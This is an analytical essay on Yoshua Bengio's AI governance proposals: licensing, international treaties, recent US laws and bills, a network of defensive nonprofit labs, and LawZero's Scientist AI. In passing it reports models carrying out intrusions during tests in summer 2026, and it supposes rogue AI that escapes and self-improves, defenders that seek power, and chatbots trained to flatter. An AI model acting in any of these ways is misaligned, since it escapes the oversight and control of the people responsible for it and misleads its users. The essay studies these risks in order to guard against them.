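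Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weaker when the risk is loss of control. They object that restrictions on AI companies punish toolmakers for what criminals do with the tools. But in the incidents of summer 2026, the companies' own models carried out the intrusions, so a licensing rule would have put the burden on the organisations responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan are also wary of governments using emergency powers to bypass normal lawmaking, but a legislature could create a licensing system through ordinary legislation.

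### Large companies and open models

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licences would entrench the largest companies. If thousands of products use the same model, one security flaw affects all of them. If every employer uses it to screen applicants, the same person may be rejected everywhere. A handful of companies would also have great influence over what people can say to a chatbot and how it replies.

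The objection that licensing protects incumbents is in some tension with the claim that nobody can enforce it, because licensing cannot protect them if it does not restrain their competitors. Both could be true if small, law-abiding companies obeyed the rule and criminals did not. From Bengio's perspective, that would be the worst outcome, because it would concentrate power without stopping misuse.

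Bengio conceded in the testimony that licences could concentrate power in a few corporations. He wanted to require "a substantial fraction" of licence holders to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding, a duty to serve the global public good, or both. Publicly funded licence holders would give governments an alternative to the large companies, but the proposal would do less for a small private company that could not afford the safety case. Bengio did not say how large the fraction should be or who would choose its members.

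Kapoor and Narayanan suspected that companies were lobbying for licences to capture the regulator. OpenAI did support licensing in 2023, but it had turned against the idea by May 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

Open models are the hardest case for a licensing system. When a company publishes a trained model, anyone can study it, adapt it or use it to compete with the company. Kapoor and Narayanan think a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits would find and address more risks than a few licensed firms. Bengio replies that publication cannot be undone. He notes that researchers removed the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 with little effort and for a few hundred dollars. Once a powerful model is on many machines, a regulator cannot find every copy,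 withdraw the model's licence or switch it off.

Bengio would allow some open models, but he wants a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful one is safe to publish. This is reasonable for a model that would be dangerous no matter who used it, but the regulator would also have to weigh the research and competition lost when it blocks a release. A national regulator also cannot make the decision for a developer abroad.

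### Standards, trade pressure and a treaty

For this reason, Bengio paired national rules with international ones. Countries would agree on minimum standards, their own regulators would enforce them, and governments would use trade barriers to pressure countries that did not join. The testimony links to a similar 2023 proposal by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify countries and members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified ones. In his December statement, Bengio suggested that countries outside the agreement might also lose access to the AI supply chain.

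Bengio also wanted a worldwide treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, but leaves reactor licensing to national regulators. Bengio's agency would standardise access permissions, cybersecurity measures, safety restrictions and fairness requirements. Fairness may be the hardest of these to agree on, because countries disagree more about it than about whether to keep control of AI.

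Bengio (2023), in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, advised the US to negotiate with China first. The two countries would also promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or destabilise each other's government and economy. The G7 and other countries could join later. Poorer countries without advanced AI would need a reason to accept monitoring, so he wanted the treaty to give them a share of the benefits.

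The main practical objection is that nobody could verify such a treaty. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although inspectors can look for a physical material, enriched uranium. Bengio uses the same comparison to argue for monitoring: "Governments know where uranium is." He wants them also to know where to find the most advanced models and the hardware needed to train them.

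Verifying a treaty looks plausible for large training runs, because they need buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could find. It looks much less plausible for small training runs or copies of existing models. A better algorithm could bring dangerous training below whatever threshold the treaty sets, and a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in secret.

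Scientists from China and the West, including Bengio, proposed a more modest first step in 2024. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted an international body to ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and "tripwires". It could later set standards for verifying that each state was enforcing its own rules. The R Street Institute (2023) put more weight on professional and nongovernmental bodies, which already develop ethical norms for AI and help coordinate international efforts. These bodies can work without a treaty, but they cannot stop a company or government that ignores them.

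Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, go further than Bengio in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances until development could continue without catastrophic risks, while letting people keep today's safe applications. Under Bengio's 2023 plan, a developer could continue once it proved its own system safe. A halt would require governments to give up much more, but it would be simpler to check because inspectors would only need to detect forbidden work, not judge a complicated safety case.

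Bengio has since moved closer to this position. In October 2025, he signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders is stricter. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

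### Bengio's campaign after the testimony

In the May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and his co-authors asked governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable future models and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. Stuart Russell, a co-author, complained in comments published with the paper's announcement that there were more regulations on sandwich shops than on AI companies (University of Oxford, 2024).

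That summer, Bengio supported a much weaker measure, California's bill SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down, but they would not have needed permission. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly on the grounds that smaller models outside its scope could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to any rule based on computing power or cost.

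Politics was moving away from licensing by then. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government now worried about overregulation and opposed to state laws, but also an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks. Bengio's requests in November 2025, as Hersey reported them, were close to that consensus. Bengio asked for more transparency about how companies manage risk and suggested the EU's AI Act as a model.

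After the incidents of summer 2026, Bengio returned to the stronger demand. In his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, he called for frontier AI to be licensed, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. Companies had claimed that they would slow down if they could, and Bengio said that they can.

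He also asked for compulsory liability insurance, which was not in the testimony. Because insurers pay for accidents, they will charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them, which gives developers a financial reason to be careful even if the regulator is slow. This should work for incidents such as a break-in at another company. It works less well for a global catastrophe, which could cost more than any insurer can pay and might leave no survivors to make a claim.

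Three weeks later, Bengio and Hinton were among about 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed an open letter. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, but the scientists considered it insufficient. LeCun did not sign, and has argued the incidents were mainly engineering failures.

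*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes a proposed body with a narrower job than the agency in the testimony. It would standardise containment and track containment failures, but not license models. LeCun's explanation does not really count against this proposal, since shared standards and public accident reports are ordinary ways of preventing engineering failures.

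### The law in December 2026

Governments have adopted several of Bengio's measures, but mostly the ones that leave the final decision to the developer.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Law in California; New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027 |
| Independent audits | Illinois will require them from 2028 |
| Registration | New York registers large developers; the EU requires notice of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
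| Government approval before release | China requires it in effect for many public chatbots; only proposed in the US |
| Licences for people who use advanced models | No US law |
| Regulator's decision on open release | No US law |
| Regulator's off-switch | Only proposed in the US, in a weaker form |
| Worldwide safety treaty and UN agency | Neither exists |

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It protects whistleblowers and gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the US and abroad. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will allow only 72 hours to report such an incident and can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier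 AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model.

The EU's AI Act is broader, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that it was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. China comes closer to licensing, because many generative AI services must pass a security assessment before public release. Those rules largely control content, so they are a poor guide to how licensing for catastrophic risk would work.

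The proposal in Congress closest to Bengio's is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Bengio wanted, whereas a government that can only block models has to find a problem before it can stop a company. Bengio also wanted approval before full training. The incidents of summer 2026 show why, because they happened during tests and a rule about release alone would not have covered them.

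Two other proposals would give the government power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Some supporters of the version introduced in July want private companies to do much of the checking. In a press release collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom praises a "competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition could make audits cheaper and better, but verifiers who need developers' business might also compete by being lenient.

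The other proposal is the SAFE AI Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would include an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, as well as civil penalties. Bengio had asked for criminal penalties. A separate bill from July has a provision similar to his off-switch. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The company would have to carry out the order, whereas Bengio wanted a switch the regulator could use itself.

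A federal law could also weaken the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and included a similar override. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place.

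In 2023, Bengio held up Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as a model. The bill would have set broad objectives and left the details to regulations, which officials could update as the technology changed. Bengio admired this flexibility, but critics complained that it left the most important decisions until later. The bill died in committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has since suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and the release of models, Nichols reports. The board is still only an idea, but it would be closer to the agency Bengio asked for than anything in AIDA.

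## A network of nonprofit laboratories to build defensive AI

Bengio did not expect laws and treaties to stop every dangerous AI. Some countries will have weak rules or none, and companies and armies may skimp on safety to get ahead of their rivals. Terrorists will ignore the rules, and careless developers will break them by accident. Regulators may act too late because nobody has agreed on how to measure the risks. He concludes that "humanity needs a Plan B" in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, published in the Journal of Democracy two months after the hearing.

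Bengio's plan B is defensive AI, which would protect people against rogue AI and against attackers who use AI. He imagines armies of AI "trolls" that study each target's online history before trying to change their mind, and cyberattacks that coordinate millions of viruses in ways no human team could devise. He reasons that if the attacker is smarter than people, the defenders will need AI that is too.

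### The design and the reasons for it

In his testimony, Bengio only sketched the secure laboratories that would do this work, but the article gives the full design. Several laboratories in several democracies would share their results with each other but keep many of those results secret from everyone else. They would be nonprofit and independent of governments, although governments would provide most of the money. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards for all of them and might pool their computing power and some of their funding.

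Bengio wants several countries involved partly because computer viruses cross borders, so governments would have to deploy the defences together. If one democracy collapsed, the others would still have AI of similar power. He also thinks science works better this way, since the early advances in deep learning came from a few laboratories that competed a little and built on each other's work. In his August 2023 advice to a US government committee, he suggested that the members might be the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

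Bengio rejects a for-profit laboratory because its investors would want it to keep discoveries from competitors and to sell as much as possible. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. He rejects a government laboratory because a government could turn the AI against foreign rivals or its own political opponents. The democracies would therefore negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out such uses.

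The case for secrecy is that a rogue AI could read any description of the defences against it published on the internet. Bengio also expects people who build a rogue AI to start from the latest published research, so laboratories that kept their advances private could stay ahead. They would still share useful by-products, such as medical advances, and some safety methods. He wants the laboratories linked to a global institution such as the UN to spread those methods and to keep a few rich countries from holding all the power. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a blog post introducing the article, Bengio writes that the plan depends on having no single point of failure.

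### If one laboratory loses control

Bengio accepts that one of these laboratories might create a rogue AI. If that laboratory had worked alone and was far ahead, its system could become the dominant power on the planet. If the laboratories had been sharing their progress, the rogue AI would instead face several good AIs at least as capable as it is.

How far one laboratory can get ahead of the others depends on how quickly they share results. As a rough illustration, if ability doubles every year and the laboratories exchange results once a month, the leader is at most about 6% ahead just before an exchange. If AI takes over much of the research and ability doubles every month, the leader could become twice as capable as the others between exchanges. Bengio takes this kind of acceleration seriously. His later paper, *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International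 Security*, describes how a company that had trained one AI researcher could run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of them. A rogue AI might also improve itself after escaping, before anyone noticed it was missing.

Defensive AIs may not be enough even if they are as capable as the AI they defend against, because Bengio's reply to LeCun about attack being easier than defence also applies to his own network. Four defensive AIs might design a vaccine against a new pathogen within days, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to billions of others. The network looks more useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can find and repair a flaw before an attacker exploits it.

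More laboratories also mean more places where something can go wrong. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 2% chance per year of producing a rogue AI, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ ≈ 9.6%,

compared with 2% for a single laboratory. The chance that all five fail in the same year is only about three in a billion. If nobody could stop a rogue AI from a single laboratory, the network would be safer only if the other laboratories could stop about four out of five such incidents. This calculation leaves out rogue AIs from elsewhere, which are the main reason to have the network.

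The proposal also assumes that the laboratories fail for different reasons. If they all adopt the same flawed training method, they may all lose control of their AI at about the same time. Bengio wants them to pursue diverse approaches and to share what they learn. Both are sensible, but it would be hard to keep five laboratories' approaches diverse once one of them had found a better method.

### Alignment, secrecy and the funders

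The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to build the defenders. Bengio concedes that even a slightly misaligned defender might start to seek power itself, so the network would have to solve alignment before it could safely do its job. If it succeeded, ordinary developers could use the same methods and would create fewer rogue AIs by accident, but the network would still be needed to defend against people who release them deliberately. In the meantime, governments can start on the conventional defences that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, though these would not stop every attack by a superhuman system.

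Secrecy makes the defenders harder to check, because outside researchers often find problems that a system's developers have missed, and they cannot examine a system they know nothing about. The laboratories could review each other's work, but they would share funders and probably many assumptions. In his later security paper, Bengio suggests sharing methods for evaluating risks and building guardrails, while holding back research that makes AI more capable. He admits that the two overlap, because a good guardrail has to predict harm, and better prediction requires a more capable AI.

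Public money brings its own risks. Bengio wants the laboratories to be independent of governments but to work closely with their national-security agencies, which would help identify threats and deploy defences. An AI that finds security flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack, so an agency that receives it for defence could use it as a weapon. Joint funding would restrain governments that distrust each other, but it would do less to restrain allies who all wanted an advantage over the same rival.

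Bengio limits membership to democracies because he thinks dictators make worse decisions about dangerous technology. He compares a dictator to a machine-learning system that considers only one interpretation of its data, and a democracy to one that weighs every plausible interpretation. But China might well see the network as a bid for dominance, whatever its rules said. It would be a secret project by an intelligence alliance to build the world's most capable AI, and outsiders could not inspect the laboratories to check that they followed the rules. Bengio himself warns that racing to reach human-level AI before adversaries could greatly increase the risk of a rogue AI. His advice to start negotiating with China first would help only if the talks covered the network as well as regulation.

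### A single project or a halt

Some people would prefer one large project, run by one government or several. It would need only one set of guards and inspectors, and it could bring together the best researchers and most of the computing power. But there would be nobody to counterbalance it if it lost control of its AI, or if its leaders used the AI to take power.

Bengio considered such plans in the security paper. He thought outright nationalisation of AI companies was unlikely in the political climate of the time, but saw some promise in partnerships that put the most advanced work under government security and let companies sell safe products based on it. By then, he was asking who should develop AI at and beyond the human level, as well as who should defend against it. He again suggested a network of nonprofit laboratories, giving it a considerably larger role than he had in 2023.

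Bengio gave CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as an example of an organisation at arm's length from the governments that fund it. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because CERN's member states govern it through a council and its founding convention requires it to make its results public. CERN shows that countries can share an expensive laboratory for decades, but not that they can do so while keeping its work secret.

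An international halt would make it unnecessary to build superhuman AI for defense. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would presumably stop that work in Bengio's laboratories too. But a halt has to cover nearly every country to work, while a few democracies could start a network of laboratories next year. And if somebody broke the halt in secret, the rest of the world might have no AI able to respond.

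*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) takes a middle course. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the world to have "the option to buy time" but did not ask for a halt. This option would suit the network, because its laboratories would need time to make their defenders safe. Bengio's support for a ban on superintelligence is harder to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which requires defenders that match or surpass any rogue AI. The two are compatible only if the laboratories work on safety first and do not build superhuman agents in the meantime.

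### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio has since started LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory that takes roughly this approach. It grew out of Mila and was incorporated in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Bengio launched it publicly that June. Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system that would estimate what is true without pursuing goals of its own. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* describes it as a check on other AI models.

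In July, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed account of the design, the safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think AI systems pick up goals in two ways: by imitating human writing, which is full of human drives, and through training that rewards them for the effects of their answers. For example, a chatbot rewarded for pleasing people may learn to flatter them.

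Scientist AI has three stages:

1. **Preparing the data.** If a web page states that a medicine is safe, the training data records that a certain author made this claim on a certain date. The system has to work out separately whether the claim is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts.
2. **Predicting.** A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. For a hard question, another component can suggest intermediate steps, such as the outline of a proof, and the Predictor judges each one.
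3. **Checking.** Before an answer or action goes out, ordinary software asks the Predictor how likely it is to cause particular harms. If the extra risk compared with doing nothing is too high, the software blocks it.

Training must not reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. It can predict that a bank run will follow if it publishes a gloomy forecast, but it gets no reward for causing or preventing one. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. If a larger system needs to act, explicit code that people can inspect must supply the plan, which the Predictor then checks.

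The central theorem sets a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when all possible Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

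Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but only argue that R and C are small. They expect R to be small because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, which is very unlikely to happen through random errors. They expect C to be small because the training signal doesn't favour such a pattern. The worry is that one hidden goal in the network could produce all of those errors together, so they might be less rare than they look. They reply that a hidden goal would still have to show up either in the explanations or in a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions, but they concede that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

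This work is a serious attempt at the alignment problem that the 2023 plan left open, but it is still far from a working defence. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. Their safety argument also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, questions that attackers design to fool the system, or several Predictors working together. The last two gaps matter here because a defensive AI would face attackers every day, and a network of laboratories would probably run many Predictors at once.

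A guardrail also protects only the systems it is attached to, and a terrorist would not attach one. For now, Scientist AI is better suited to helping well-meaning developers keep control of their AI than to fighting a rogue AI that already exists. It could help fight a rogue AI by predicting what an attacker will do, but people or other software would have to respond.

### How close LawZero comes to the 2023 plan

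LawZero began with private money, reportedly US$30 million from donors. In August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms. In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, according to LawZero (2026).

On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment of up to C$300 million in public money from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

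| The 2023 design | LawZero in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Yes |
| Mostly public money | Up to C$300 million from two democracies, alongside private donations |
| Several independent laboratories | One organisation in Montreal, with an office planned in Berlin |
| Independent of governments | Has its own board, but relies on two governments for much of its funding |
| Only works on defence against rogue AI | Also wants to help with scientific discovery |
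| Keeps defensive research secret | Published its main safety case |
| Umbrella body linked to the UN | None |

Staff in LawZero's Berlin office would work for the same organisation as those in Montreal and probably use the same methods. The office is therefore not a second independent laboratory, and it could not provide the balance Bengio wanted if the Montreal staff made a serious mistake. Publishing the safety case, however, improves on the 2023 plan, at least for now. Other researchers can look for errors in the proof before anyone relies on it, and the design does not yet contain operational defences that an attacker could study.

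LawZero (2026) appointed its board in January, with Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair. The other members are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose and Mila's president, Valérie Pisano, who had helped Bengio revise the Journal of Democracy article. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, was the first member of a separate advisory council. The board and council are supposed to protect LawZero's mission and help it raise money. Their members come from several countries but do not represent governments or voters, so the two bodies do not provide the multilateral oversight that Bengio proposed.

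The funders have interests of their own. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) mentions it together with support for Cohere, a commercial AI company, under the two countries' Sovereign Technology Alliance. Reducing dependence on foreign technology is a national economic interest, though very different from seeking dominance, and Bengio had warned that such interests could pull a laboratory away from its mission. NVIDIA's donation raises a similar question, since the company earns much of its money by selling chips to the developers whose systems worry him.

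### The letter to company staff

On 8 October 2026, Bengio asked researchers at the leading AI companies to leave if safety was their priority. He addressed his letter in Transformer, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, to people he trained and people who learned from his work. He admits that company staff have more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model.

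The letter gives independent laboratories, the backup plan, a more urgent role than they had in 2023 because Bengio no longer expects governments to regulate AI sufficiently in time. He writes that LawZero can set its own direction because it answers to no shareholders, and that he has a plan to "secure billions more" in funding. He thinks it lacks time and people.

Bengio is also recruiting for his side, and his appeal to conscience does not remove the risk that, if the most cautious employees leave, less cautious colleagues will make the decisions about the next model. Independent researchers usually cannot test an unreleased system unless its developer gives them access, and the incidents of summer 2026 came to light largely because companies searched their own records. His advice is therefore more convincing for someone who wants to invent a safer way to train AI than for someone whose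 job is to catch a dangerous model before its release.
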